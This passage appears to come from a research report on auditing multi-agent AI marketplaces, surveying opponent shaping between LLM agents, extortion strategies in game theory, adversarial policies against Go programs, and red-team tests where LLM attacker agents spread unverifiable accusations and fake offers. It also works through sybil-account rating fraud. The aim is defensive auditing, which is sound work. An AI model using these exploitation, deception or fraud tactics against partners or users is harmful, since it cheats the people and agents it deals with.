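Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, tested whether one language model could shape another into being exploited. Both agents were copies of Gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model with about 2 billion parameters. The victim was a naive learner that adjusted its parameters after every episode of 20 rounds. The shaper, called ShapeLLM, played five episodes in a row against the same learner and adjusted its own parameters only after the fifth. Its prompt included a running count of how often each outcome had occurred across all episodes so far, which gave it information about the effect of the learner's updates.

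In this prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector earns 4 instead of 5, and the other payoffs match those of the trade. Two naive learners ended up defecting and earned 1.00 each. When a shaper replaced one of them, the shaper earned 3.96 and the remaining learner earned 0.10. A fixed extortioner could earn at most about 3.67 in this game without leaving its partner worse off than under mutual defection. The shaper exceeded that limit, and its partner would have earned ten times as much by always defecting.

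The shaper cooperated often at first, then quickly cut back, held its cooperation at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and finally reduced it almost to nothing. A plausible reason the learner did not respond by defecting more is that it had almost stopped defecting and so had little recent experience of what defecting would earn.

The results were similar when the researchers chose learners that initially cooperated about 25%, 50% or 75% of the time and trained a new shaper against each. Giving a naive learner a summary of the current episode did not turn it into a shaper, and both sides still earned 1.00. Shaping depended on training over several of the partner's updates.

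Shaping helped both agents when their interests were closer. In the stag hunt, two players earn 4 each if both hunt a stag, but a player who hunts a stag alone gets nothing, so hunting hares is safer. Pairs of naive learners averaged 1.30 each because most settled for hares. When a shaper played a naive learner, each earned 3.96. Garcia Segura and colleagues also changed the prisoner's dilemma so that the shaper received 6 for mutual cooperation. With that change, the shaper taught the learner to cooperate and cooperated in return, which raised the learner's earnings from 1.00 to 2.86.

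The shaper's goal determined whether the learner gained or lost. Even a well-meant goal can produce a bad outcome. The researchers considered rewarding the shaper for the two players' combined earnings, but this would shift the equilibrium to one in which the shaper cooperates and the learner defects.

The experiment tested one small model in games with two possible actions, where each agent answered with a single word or letter. The agents could not negotiate, explain themselves or reason before they moved. Larger models might recognise that they are being exploited, or they might be better at exploiting others. The learner also updated its parameters every 20 rounds using only its games with the shaper, whereas a company that retrains its agents would normally combine data from many partners.

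### Agents that adapt within a conversation

An agent can adapt even when its parameters are frozen. A language model can change its behaviour in response to earlier parts of a conversation, which researchers call in-context learning. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google, tested whether a partner can exploit this kind of adaptation. In the study, small neural networks, rather than language models, played 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player earned 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it earned 2 and the other lost 1.

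The study took the process apart in three steps:

1. The researchers trained an agent against many randomly chosen fixed strategies. It learned to work out which strategy it was facing and to switch to the best reply during the game.
2. They froze that agent's parameters and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it, by making cooperation the frozen agent's best reply while cooperating less itself.
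3. They trained two such extortioners against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation, and both became more cooperative.

In the main experiment, learning agents played half their games against each other and half against random fixed strategies, without knowing which kind of partner they had. They learned to cooperate with each other, but two changes to the training made them defect instead. One was telling each agent who its partner was, so that it no longer had to infer this from the partner's moves. The other was removing the fixed strategies, so that the agents met only other learners.

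With a more standard learning method, some pairs of extortioners began to cooperate but then fell back into mutual defection. The learning method also affected how well the attack worked in the second step. The extortioner earned about 0.9 with one method and about 1.25 with the other, compared with 1 from mutual cooperation.

### Whether exploitability is a flaw

It is easy to build an agent that nobody can exploit, since a program that always defects never earns less than 1 in the trade. But no partner can persuade that program to cooperate, so it will never earn 3 from a fair partner. An agent that responds to incentives earns 1.91 even against the extortioner with a factor of 3. Weis and colleagues go further and argue that agents learn to cooperate because each can extort the other. In their experiments, cooperation disappeared when agents no longer needed to adapt.

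Meulemans and colleagues had found something similar. In their simulations, agents that take account of others' learning escaped mutual defection only when their group also included naive learners, which others could exploit. In a simplified version of Cleanup, the game about a polluted river and apples, naive learners did more than their share of the cleaning for a shaper, but still earned more than they did with partners trained by other methods.

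Mutual extortion leads to cooperation because both sides keep adapting, so each can influence the other. This argument doesn't cover an adversary that trains an extortionate strategy in private and then fixes it, because the victim keeps adapting but can no longer influence the adversary. Weis and colleagues created this imbalance in their second step, and the result was extortion. But the victim in that step was trained only on fixed strategies, so we don't know how well the cooperative agents from the main experiment would resist a new attacker.

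A useful test is whether a learning agent earns less than it would from mutual defection. An agent that earns 1.91 from an extortioner gets a bad deal, but it still does better than it would with no cooperation. An agent that earns 0.10 when it could have had 1 from mutual defection is worse off because it learns, and its ability to adapt cannot justify that loss. The naive learners in the M-FOS and ShapeLLM experiments earned less than the mutual defection payoff.

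### Strategies that make extortion unprofitable

Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, looked for fixed strategies that punish greed. They call a strategy unbending if an extortioner earns less against it the more it demands. One kind is a generous mirror image of extortion. Instead of securing a larger share of the gains, the player accepts a larger share of any shortfall from full cooperation:

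3 − own average = 2 × (3 − partner's average)

When an extortioner meets this player, both equations must hold at once, which determines both sides' earnings. The table compares these earnings with those from a game against a partner that always cooperates.

| Extortion factor | Extortioner and full cooperator | Extortioner and unbending player |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (fair) | 3.00 and 3.00 | 3.00 and 3.00 |
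| 2 | 3.50 and 2.25 | 2.33 and 1.67 |
| 3 | 3.73 and 1.91 | 2.20 and 1.40 |
| 5 | 3.94 and 1.59 | 2.11 and 1.22 |

At a factor of 3, resisting instead of giving in lowers the unbending player's earnings by 0.51 a round, but it lowers the extortioner's by 1.53. An extortioner that learns from its earnings will therefore reduce its demands until both sides earn 3. If the extortioner's strategy is fixed, the unbending player will keep earning 1.40 a round instead of the 1.91 it would earn by giving in.

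The generous player has a more serious weakness against a partner that always defects. It still cooperates in two rounds out of nine and earns 0.78, less than the 1 it would get by defecting, while the defector earns 1.89. A profit-seeking adversary would rather cooperate and earn 3, but a competitor that wants to harm the generous player could keep its earnings below 1 indefinitely.

Steering can also fail because a learner that adjusts in small steps can get stuck defecting. *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (Chen and Fu, 2023) pairs the unbending player with such a learner. In one of the paper's examples, applied to the game in which a gift costs 1 and is worth 4, the learner gets stuck if it starts by returning fewer than one in seven acts of cooperation and never cooperating after a defection. Each small step towards cooperation then lowers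 its earnings, so it slides to constant defection. It earns 2.22 a round, although full cooperation would earn it 3. The unbending player loses 0.56 a round, whereas it would lose nothing under mutual defection.

Honest partners lose little from unbending strategies as long as nobody makes mistakes. Chen, Geng and colleagues (2024) studied one such strategy, PSO Gambler, in *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations*. It earns the full payoff of 3 with unconditional cooperators and with copies of itself. In their simulated populations, it became the most common strategy and kept extortioners to less than a third.

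Mistakes are more of a problem. PSO Gambler always defects after a round in which it defected and its partner cooperated. If it defects once by accident against a partner that always cooperates, it will keep defecting, and the partner will earn 0 until one of them makes another mistake. The auditor should therefore test unbending agents with a small rate of random errors.

### Limiting what an agent learns from strangers

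Another defence is to limit how much the agent learns from any one partner. There is little direct evidence on how well this works. The closest evidence comes from an extension of Chen and Fu's model in which both players learn, but at different speeds. The slower learner has more influence over the outcome, and the unbending player can enforce fairness even when it learns quickly, as long as it stays partly unbending.

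An operator can apply the principle by limiting each partner's share of the data in every update, which limits the partner's influence on what the agent learns. With a limit of 2% per partner, an adversary needs 25 accounts to supply half of the data, so the limit depends on identity checks that stop one party from opening many accounts. The limit also prevents an honest regular customer with unusual needs from teaching the agent to meet them.

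The agent could also test its beliefs occasionally. If ShapeLLM's victim stopped defecting and so forgot what defection earned, a trial defection would have reminded it. Against an exploiter that always defects, a trial defection earns the agent 1 instead of 0. If the agent defects in 5% of rounds, an honest partner that always cooperates earns an average of 2.85 per round instead of 3. If the partner retaliates, both will lose more.

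Neither measure stops an adversary from shaping an agent within a single conversation. The operator can clear the agent's memory between deals, but the agent then forgets which partners have cheated it. Weis and colleagues' results suggest that removing the agent's need to work out what kind of partner it has may also remove its reason to learn to cooperate.

### Refusing unequal terms

People often refuse to let an extortioner profit, even when giving in would earn them more. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) reports experiments in which people played against either an extortionate or a generous strategy. The extortionate strategies earned more than each of their human opponents but less than the generous strategies. People playing against extortioners held back some of their cooperation, which reduced their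 own gains and the extortioners' gains even more.

This resistance can fade. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that extortion beat generosity when games were long and people knew they were playing against a computer. More than half of the extortionate strategies earned a higher average payoff than mutual cooperation would have given them. People may see no point in punishing a program that cannot learn from it. AI agents that reason the same way would give in to any adversary that convinced them its strategy was fixed.

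An imbalance of power makes extortion more likely. Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016) found in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* that extortionate strategies readily appear when players differ in strategic power. A marketplace with a few large buyers and many small sellers could have the same problem, even if all the agents run on the same model.

A designer can build in a rule that the agent stops cooperating with any partner whose gain above 1 is more than 1.5 times the agent's own. This rule shuts out the extortioner with a factor of 3, but it can also shut out honest partners that sometimes fail to cooperate by accident. If an honest partner fails in 10% of rounds and the agent always cooperates, the agent averages 2.7 and the partner 3.2. The ratio of their gains above 1 is then about 1.3, which is within the limit. Over only ten rounds, though, there is a 26%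 chance that the partner will fail at least twice, which pushes the ratio above 1.5. Judging over 100 rounds cuts the chance of a wrongful refusal to about 4% but gives an extortioner longer to profit.

The rule also requires the agent to know what its partner earns. In a real market the agent usually won't know this, and a partner can exaggerate its costs to make an unequal deal look fair. An unequal split may also be justified, for example if one side did most of the work.

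A simpler rule limits losses without judging fairness. Each time the agent cooperates with a defector, it earns 1 less than it would under mutual defection. It could stop cooperating once these losses reach 5. An honest partner that fails 10% of the time has a 1-in-100,000 chance of failing in five given consecutive rounds, so the rule rarely punishes accidents. But the agent must not offset losses against all its earlier gains, because an adversary could then cooperate for 50 rounds, give the agent a surplus of 100, and cheat 105 times before the rule took effect. The rule also doesn't prevent extortion that leaves the agent with more than 1 per round.

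### Training a shaper against the agent

The second step of Weis and colleagues' study can serve as an audit. The auditor freezes the agent and trains a shaper against it, much as researchers do when they look for adversarial policies, which are strategies trained to make one particular agent fail. The auditor then compares what the agent earns with what it would earn if both sides always defected.

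1. Calculate what the agent earns under mutual defection and under mutual cooperation. In the trade, these figures are 1 and 3.
2. Freeze the agent's parameters but leave its memory and instructions working, so that it can still adapt during a game. If it goes on training after deployment, freezing would remove the weakness that the test is looking for. In that case, save a copy, let the copy learn as usual during each trial, and restore the original before the next one.
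3. Train a shaper to maximise its own total earnings over the whole trial. For an agent that keeps training, each trial must include several of its updates.
4. Train another shaper to minimise the agent's earnings, which represents an adversary that wants to do damage.
5. Test the trained shapers on fresh copies of the agent, and record both sides' earnings round by round.

The table shows how to read some possible results in the trade.

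| Agent earns | Shaper earns | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | The shaper found nothing better than cooperating |
| 1.91 | 3.73 | The shaper extorts the agent, which still gains from cooperating |
| 0.78 | 1.89 | The agent would do better by always defecting |
| 1 | 1 | The shaper could neither exploit the agent nor get it to cooperate |

The generous unbending player shows why the auditor needs both shapers. A shaper built to profit will cooperate with the player, and each will earn 3, while a shaper built to do damage can reduce the player's earnings to 0.78. An agent that always defects would pass the test with a score of 1, so the auditor should also pair each agent it tests with honest partners and check that the agent earns close to 3.

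An average for the whole trial can hide exploitation. Suppose the shaper cooperates for 50 rounds and then defects for 50 while the agent continues to cooperate. The agent averages 1.5 per round, which is above 1, but it earned nothing in the second half and would keep earning nothing if the trial went on. The auditor should also compare the agent's recent average with 1, and extend the trial if that average is still falling.

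Garcia Segura and colleagues trained all their agents on a single graphics processor, so the test is affordable for small models. It costs much more for a large model, because the model must respond in every round of training. An auditor with access to the agent only through a paid service can still start a new conversation for each trial, but the provider must guarantee that the underlying model does not change during the test.

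## Training an attacker against the mechanism and reading the result

An auditor can train an attacker against a whole mechanism as well as against a single agent. Agents that always defect are simpler to write and can also be used to test the mechanism. But honest agents soon learn to avoid them, so a mechanism that survives them may still fail against an adversary that adapts.

### What trained attackers find

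In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) compared crude opponents with trained ones in contests between simulated robots. In one contest, a runner tries to get past a blocker. The researchers kept the runner's policy fixed and trained a new blocker to beat it.

| Blocker | Games it won |
|---|---|
| Moves at random, or not at all | under 1% |
| Learned by ordinary play | 47% |
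| Trained against this runner | 86% |

The third blocker lay on the ground in contorted positions and never stood up. Seeing it made the runner move badly. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of the games. Training this blocker took less than 3% as many steps as training the runner. Tests against only random and motionless blockers would have made the runner look almost unbeatable.

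Greater skill does not remove the problem. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacker trained against KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than people do. The attacker wins by luring KataGo into forming a ring of stones that KataGo then fails to defend. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attacker won 97.3% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting of 4,096 search steps per move. It could still win when KataGo used 10 million steps. The attacker plays so poorly that amateurs beat it. One of the researchers learned to carry out the attack by hand.

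In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. For the first, KataGo's developer had already added examples of the attack to its training. The original attacker lost every game against this version, but won 92% after further training that took 8% of the computing power spent on the defence. For the second, the researchers trained a defender and an attacker in turn for nine rounds. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers, but the last attacker won 42% of games even when the defender used 65,536 search steps per move. For the third, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with another, and a retrained attacker won 78% of games.

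These defences did make attacks harder, and Tseng and colleagues found that defending against one fixed attack is easy. After a designer repairs a mechanism, the auditor therefore has to train a new attacker, because the old one will probably fail even if the repair is poor. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that plant instructions in what an agent reads, automates this by searching for new attacks against whatever defence is in place. The defences that resisted it best restricted where an agent could get the inputs for its actions, instead of trying to recognise hostile text.

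A cooperation mechanism needs a different measure of success from a zero-sum game like Go, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Gleave and colleagues chose zero-sum games because, when agents can gain by cooperating, even the best strategy may be exploitable. An agent that cooperates in the trade risks earning 0, but cooperating can still be the right choice. The auditor should therefore measure how much honest agents earn, not how often the attacker earns more than they do.

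### Early attacks on cooperative learning

In a preliminary draft, *Adversarial Attacks in Cooperative AI*, Fujimoto and Pedersen (2021) argued that techniques that help agents learn to cooperate also give attackers new targets, and considered three such techniques.

In the first technique, agents maintain a public estimate of what each of them privately knows. Fujimoto and Pedersen tested an attack on it in a game where two players each receive one of 12 items, exchange signals, and then privately request a swap. Both score 1 if their requests match and 0 otherwise. Without the attack, groups almost always learned the best strategy within 1,000 episodes. During training, the attack altered the estimates, which are numbers between 0 and 1. Even the smallest alteration, 0.3, made a statistically significant difference over five runs. But 0.3 is a large change on that scale, and the attacker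 needed access to the victims' internal settings, which few participants in a market would have.

The second technique replaces many agents' observations with their average. Suppose 100 agents' readings are each off by about 0.01 at random. The errors mostly cancel, leaving the average off by about 0.001. If an adversary shifts every reading by 0.01 in the same direction, the average moves by the full 0.01, although no single reading looks unusual.

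The third technique classifies agents' strategies as cooperative or defecting by whether a measure of their behaviour crosses a threshold. Fujimoto and Pedersen proposed training an attacker that earns a reward of 1 whenever its victims fail to cooperate and 0 otherwise. They ran no experiments on the second and third attacks, so they have evidence only for the first.

### The testing procedure

A complete test compares the market with and without the mechanism under increasingly capable attacks.

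1. Run both versions of the market without adversaries for the full length of the test.
2. Add fixed attackers to both. Include some that always defect and some that build a good record before they cheat.
3. Let an attacker adapt. After each run, revise its instructions or continue its training, and keep every version. Run each version against both markets.
4. Repeat the runs with new random seeds, the numbers that determine a simulation's chance events, and with different models for the honest agents and the attacker.
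5. Average honest agents' earnings for each attacker and report the lowest average. Then run that attacker again on fresh seeds, because the lowest of several results is often partly bad luck.

The third step requires choosing the attacker's goal carefully. In *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (Kumar, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a language model repeatedly rewrote the rules that two teams of agents followed. When the free-riding team was rewarded for its own score, it learned to contribute enough to avoid punishment, and both teams scored about 0.78. When it was rewarded for lowering the other team's score, it held that score at about 0.20. An auditor who tried only the first goal would have missed most of the possible damage.

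In another game, where teams gathered resources on a board, attackers rewarded for their own score just built their own projects. The two teams' scores had a correlation of only 0.09, so the attack barely affected the victims. Rewarding the attackers for the difference between the scores restored the conflict.

The search also has to test each attacker enough times to identify the strong ones. With two trial runs per version, the board-game attackers cut their victims' score to 0.13 by the fifth generation, but by the thirtieth it had risen back to 0.49. With five trial runs, the attack stayed strong, and the victims ended at about 0.18. Neither search matched a handwritten 20-line program, which eliminated every victim by the eighth turn and reduced their score to 0. The worst case should therefore be taken across the fixed attackers and all versions from the search, not just the final one.

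Ending the attacker's training early can also make a mechanism look safer than it is. *GPT-Red* (2026), which trains attacking and defending language models together, reports that simple attacks appeared early and some of the stronger, more complex ones only later. An auditor should state how long the search lasted and how much computing power it used, because finding no attack in a short search is weak evidence of safety.

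### Eight mechanisms in one marketplace

Ng and Shen carried out part of this procedure in a simulated market with 18 honest agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3, a model from late 2024. Each agent produces one of three goods at a cost of 1 per unit and gains 3 for each unit of the other two that it consumes. An agent that makes two units and swaps them for one unit of each of the other two goods earns 6 − 2 = 4. An agent that receives an offer can accept it, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing. Agents trade only with their 7 to 9 neighbours but can send public messages to everyone. The researchers told the honest agents to care only about their own earnings.

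The market ran for 200 rounds under each of eight conditions. Four agents programmed to always defect joined after round 50, four more after round 100 and another eight after round 150, making 16 defectors among 34 agents. The table shows the honest agents' average earnings per round, summed across rounds.

| Condition | Rounds 1–50, no defectors | Rounds 151–200, 16 defectors | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
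| Mediation | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Agents can cut links to defectors | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| A regulator fines and suspends defectors | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Communication only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracting | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Reputation | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaints to an adjudicator | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Mediation did best. If both sides of a trade delegated to the mediator, it carried out the exchange and neither could cheat. Delegating was free and took a single action, and agents used it for 57.8% of their trades.

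Contracting ranked below communication alone, although Tewolde and colleagues had found contracting and mediation the most effective of the mechanisms they tested. Agents here had to negotiate a separate contract for each deal. The other side rejected 723 of the 4,817 proposed contracts and let 725 expire. Agents broke 708 of the 3,330 contracts that came due, or 21.3%, despite a penalty of 6. They completed 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 under communication alone.

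The figures for each period suggest that contracting did not collapse, contrary to Ng and Shen's account. Its total earnings were 79 below those of communication alone, but 47 of that shortfall arose in the first 50 rounds, before any defector arrived. In the last 50 rounds, with 16 defectors present, contracting earned 4 more than communication alone. The contracts reduced earnings, but there is little sign that they failed under attack. The number of trades is a poor guide to welfare, since contracting produced 22% as many trades as communication alone but 93% of the earnings.

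Under costly sanctions, an agent could give up 1 unit of payoff to reduce another's by 3. With no defectors to punish, honest agents earned 41% less than under communication alone. Ng and Shen attribute the poor result to free-riding, with each agent leaving punishment to others, but this cannot fully explain the loss because unused sanctions don't reduce anyone's payoff. The honest agents may have been punishing one another, which destroys 4 units in total each time. Counting sanctions by sender and target would show whether they were.

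The reputation system gave every newcomer a perfect score of 1. After each trade, it computed a new score by giving the old score a weight of 0.9 and the latest trade a weight of 0.1. A defector that cheated its first six partners would still have a score of 0.53. The score may not have fooled other agents, since they could see one another's trade counts, but an auditor should object to the starting score before running any simulation.

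The always-defecting agents were a weak test. In five of the eight conditions, honest agents earned more in the 50 rounds after the first four defectors arrived than in the 50 rounds before, presumably because they were still learning whom to trust and how to trade. Separating the effect of this learning from the effect of the defectors would require a run with no defectors for all 200 rounds.

### Six versions of the attacker

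Ng and Shen then attacked the mediation market with agents that also ran on DeepSeek-V3. They revised the attackers' instructions after each run.

| Version | Main change | Honest agents' earnings | Change from fixed defectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic instructions to sabotage | 1,773 | +14.0% |
| 2 | General disinformation | 1,489 | −4.3% |
| 3 | False claims tied to real trades | 1,452 | −6.7% |
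| 4 | Targets the best-connected agents | 1,519 | −2.4% |
| 5 | Lies to both sides of a trading pair | 1,519 | −2.4% |
| 6 | Unverifiable claims and wasteful offers | 1,350 | −13.3% |

Honest agents could check earlier lies against a public record of trades. The sixth version cited a real trade and added an accusation that no record could disprove, for example, that a partner was saving its best prices for somebody else. The attackers sent 1,099 of these messages. They also made 766 attractive offers they never meant to honour, which used up the honest agents' attention and goods. In rounds 51 to 100, honest agents made 1,367 trades with one another, compared with 1,912 when they faced the fixed defectors.

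Their earnings stayed positive in every round, and Ng and Shen conclude that mediation was "bent but not broken".

### How far the conclusion holds

Each version was run only once, so chance could explain much of the table. The first version raised honest agents' earnings by 217, while the sixth lowered them by 206. Ng and Shen suggest that the first attackers accidentally helped by giving others more chances to trade, but the increase could also be luck.

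The six totals average 1,517, with a standard deviation of about 140. If the six versions were equally harmful and the totals varied only by chance, the lowest would typically be about 1.27 standard deviations below the average, or 1,339. The actual lowest was 1,350, so chance alone could explain it. The drop in trade between honest agents suggests that the sixth attack did have an effect, but that figure comes from the same run. If the true standard deviation between runs is 140, the auditor would need about nine runs each of the sixth version and the fixed defectors to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 206.

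Mediation is also hard to compare with the other mechanisms, because only mediation faced the adaptive attackers. Ng and Shen point out that its score of 1,350 under the sixth attack is still higher than most mechanisms scored against the fixed defectors. But those mechanisms might have lost a larger or smaller share than mediation's 13.3% against the same attackers, so the ranking under adaptive attack is unknown.

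The missing runs also matter for Ng and Shen's definition of robustness, which compares a mechanism with no mechanism under the same attack. They never ran the no-mechanism baseline, the communication-only market, against the sixth version. The nearest figure is the 1,209 that market earned against fixed defectors, which is 141 less than mediation earned under the stronger attack. Mediation might well have earned more in a direct comparison too, since hostile messages could do even more harm where agents have no safe way to trade. For now, the experiment shows only that earnings stayed positive. That is a weak test, because costly sanctions also kept earnings positive against the fixed defectors while leaving honest agents 43% worse off than with no mechanism.

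The attackers were also limited, because the simulation's code controlled their trades and made them defect every time. They could adapt only what they said and how they voted. They could not trade honestly for 100 rounds and then cheat on a large deal. They could not escape a bad record by returning under a new name, so honest agents needed to learn about each attacker only once.

Attackers in the sixth version had instructions to vote for a mediator that would force a trade through, rather than cancel it, when only one side delegated. But by Ng and Shen's description, the vote took place at the start, 50 rounds before the first attackers arrived. So the attack on the mediator's rules, potentially the most damaging one, seems never to have happened. The printed instructions also allow each attacker at most one false offer in each of its first five rounds, or 80 for all 16 attackers, far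 fewer than the 766 reported. Either the simulation's code made most of the offers or the attackers ignored the limit. An auditor should compare the logs with the instructions before drawing conclusions from a test.

*AutoDojo* also reports single estimates without repeated runs, arguing that one success is enough to show that an attacker can beat a defence. One verified theft does prove that theft is possible, but a claim that a mechanism withstands attacks, or that an attack causes a 13.3% loss, needs repeated runs.

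Such a test need not be very expensive. Running both markets under three conditions (no attack, fixed attackers and one adaptive attacker), with ten seeds for each of three models, would take 180 runs. In a market of Ng and Shen's size, that is about 816,000 agent turns, or $8,160 at one cent per turn, plus the cost of developing the attacker.

### Whether toy experiments say anything about deployed agents

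Even a perfectly repeated simulation may be a poor guide to real markets. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Tilli argues that experiments with games such as the prisoner's dilemma cannot provide robust evidence of how advanced agents will behave in the real world. She gives four reasons:

- The games are too simple to generalise from, while in more complex ones it is hard to tell cooperation from general reasoning ability.
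- Language models react strongly to how a game is described, and have probably read about the classic games in training.
- Models that are bad at pursuing goals may cooperate by accident, which gives false reassurance.
- A model may recognise that it is in a test and behave differently.

The third reason should weaken as agents improve, but the fourth may become stronger.

Tilli proposes studying the properties of agents instead. Researchers would find out how a property, such as keeping promises even when that leaves the agent worse off or wanting others to do badly, affects what happens when agents interact. They would then use many different tasks to measure how strongly a particular agent has that property. Small tasks are easier to reword than a whole market, and it is easier to hide that they are tests.

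There is some evidence that behaviour in simple games predicts behaviour elsewhere. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) tested 41 open models in six games, then had teams of agents running on the same models analyse data and write scientific reports on a shared budget. In one game, players draw on a common pool to improve their own work, but taking too much makes everyone fail. Models that drew more from the pool later produced less accurate, less complete and lower-quality reports, even after the researchers controlled for the models' size and scores on standard ability tests.

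Other results were mixed. Models that made more effort in a coordination game wrote more accurate but less complete reports. Taking more from a shared resource in one game predicted higher-quality but less accurate reports. In a nearly identical game with punishment added, taking more predicted lower-quality but more accurate reports. The researchers think how models respond to punishment is what matters, but the analysis may also have had trouble separating two such similar measures. The study found associations, not causes. It also had no adversaries, so it supports using games to choose teammates more than using them to certify a market as secure.

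Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue that security in multi-agent systems is non-compositional, meaning that agents that are each safe alone can form an unsafe system. Testing properties one agent at a time can therefore miss some failures. For example, two agents that always keep their word can still ruin a deal by committing to incompatible demands. The researchers recommend simulating attacks in an isolated environment before deployment.

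Tilli's objection applies mainly to reassuring results. Cooperation in a toy market is weak evidence that agents will cooperate in a real one. But if an attack succeeds because the rules average ratings without a limit, or let an account disappear before it is penalized, it will work wherever those rules apply, whichever model the agents use. An attack that relies on persuading one particular model must be retested on the models and instructions actually in use.

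Tilli accepts that simulations are useful for checking predictions about properties, and Ng and Shen's sixth attack suggests a prediction to check. An auditor could measure how often each model drops a reliable partner after hearing an accusation it cannot verify, then run the market with a group of models that do so often and a group that rarely do. If the group that rarely drops partners loses much less trade under the attack, the auditor can use the accusation test to screen new models before they enter the market. If both groups lose the same amount, the damage probably comes from the wasteful offers, and the platform should limit how many offers a newcomer can make.

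## A worked audit of an agent marketplace

The marketplace in this section is invented, and so are its figures, but each of its rules resembles one that real platforms use. It works as follows:

- 500 honest sellers complete 1,000 jobs a month at $20 each. A seller spends $10 on computing before it can deliver, and clears $2 after all its costs.
- Anyone can open an account for $1, and any account can both buy and sell.
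- The platform takes 10% of the price of each completed job.
- Buyers rate sellers from 0 to 100. A seller with ratings from at least ten accounts, averaging at least 90, may take half the price of a job in advance. It may have five jobs open at once.
- Every month, the platform splits a $1,000 bonus equally among all registered sellers.
- Sellers vote on the escrow rules, which govern how the platform holds and releases payments. Each account has one vote, and a majority of the votes cast decides.

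### The price of a false seller

An adversary opens 11 accounts, one to sell and ten to buy. Each buying account orders a $2 job from the seller and rates it 100. The adversary is paying itself, so it loses only the 20-cent fee on each job. At $1 per account, the false seller costs 11 × $1 + 10 × $0.20 = $13.

It can now take $10 in advance on a $20 job and deliver nothing. If it cheats one buyer at a time, the first zero lowers its average to 1,000/11 = 90.9, which is still high enough to get another advance. The second lowers it to 1,000/12 = 83.3, and the advances stop. By then it has taken $20, for a profit of $7.

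If it instead accepts five jobs at once, it collects all five advances, $50 in total, before the first complaint and makes a profit of $37. A test that runs one job at a time would miss most of the loss.

### Setting a deposit

A deposit that the seller forfeits for cheating must exceed $37 to make this attack unprofitable. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, give a more general formula for a single round. In dollars, and leaving out the small cost of tying up the money, it is

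deposit = amount the seller can take − honest profit it gives up − cost of starting again

The answer depends on who is cheating.

| Cheat | Can take | Honest profit given up | Cost of starting again | Deposit must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with its first false seller | $50 | $0 | $13 | $37 |
| The same outsider with its next one | $50 | $0 | $3 | $47 |
| Established seller that plans to return | $50 | $10 | $13 | $27 |
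| Established seller that is leaving | $50 | $10 | $0 | $40 |

The second false seller costs only $3 because the ten buying accounts can rate it too. A $50 deposit covers every case because it equals the most the seller can take.

The formula leaves out future income, so a seller with a long future in the market may need less deterrence than it implies. But Gatta and colleagues also show that a better reputation can increase the temptation to cheat, because it brings in more business and so more to steal. If the platform later let its best sellers keep 50 jobs open, each could take $500 in advances. The deposit should therefore be $10 per open advance rather than a fixed sum.

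An honest newcomer that has just finished its first ten $20 jobs has made $20 in profit, less than half of the $50 in deposits it needs for five advances. If its owner has the money, tying up $50 at 5% annual interest costs about 21 cents a month. Mistakes by the platform may cost more. If it wrongly takes the deposits of one honest seller in a hundred each month, the average monthly loss is 50 cents per honest seller.

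The platform must also decide who receives a forfeited deposit. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes paying either the harmed party or an insurance pool after an independent AI overseer confirms the misconduct. Paying the pool avoids rewarding false complaints but does not compensate the victim directly.

### Holding payment until delivery

The platform could instead abolish advances and hold the whole payment until the seller delivers. A false seller that delivers nothing would then lose the $13 it spent. An honest seller with five open jobs would have to supply $50 for computing itself, but it would be no worse off than under a full deposit, where it would have to put up $50 to receive $50 in advances.

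Holding payment is therefore the better choice here, but it is not enough when an agent has to handle a customer's money, for example to buy $500 of airline tickets. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) proposes holding fees in escrow for ordinary jobs, and adding a deposit and optional insurance for jobs where the agent must receive funds first.

Between these two options, the platform could limit how much a seller may owe at any moment. If one bad rating ended a seller's advances, a $10 limit on each account would make the first false seller lose $3, but the next would still gain $7. *AgentValve* attaches the limits to links of trust from honest agents instead of to accounts. Each payment reserves part of a limit, which good or neutral feedback releases and bad feedback permanently uses up. In tests, 10,000 false identities did not raise the total at risk. Approving a payment cost $0.04 to $0.21,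 which is at most about 1% of a $20 job but up to about 10% of a $2 one.

Escrow also lets dishonest buyers keep good work and demand a refund. An adversary with a $1 account could get $20 of work from each seller it deceives. Adversaries can also target whoever judges disputed work. A second survey titled *SoK*, this one on AI agents in commerce, describes sellers that bribe judges, run the judge themselves, or register many false judges to improve the chance that one of theirs is selected.

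The auditor also has to check what happens when nobody rules on a job. Under Ethereum's draft escrow standard for agent jobs, anyone can trigger a refund to the buyer after the deadline, even if the seller has submitted its work. This favours dishonest buyers, but automatically paying the seller would favour dishonest sellers instead.

### The bonus pool and the vote

The bonus gives each of the 500 honest sellers $2 a month, while an account costs $1. An adversary that registers n false sellers makes a first-month profit of

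1,000 × n / (500 + n) − n

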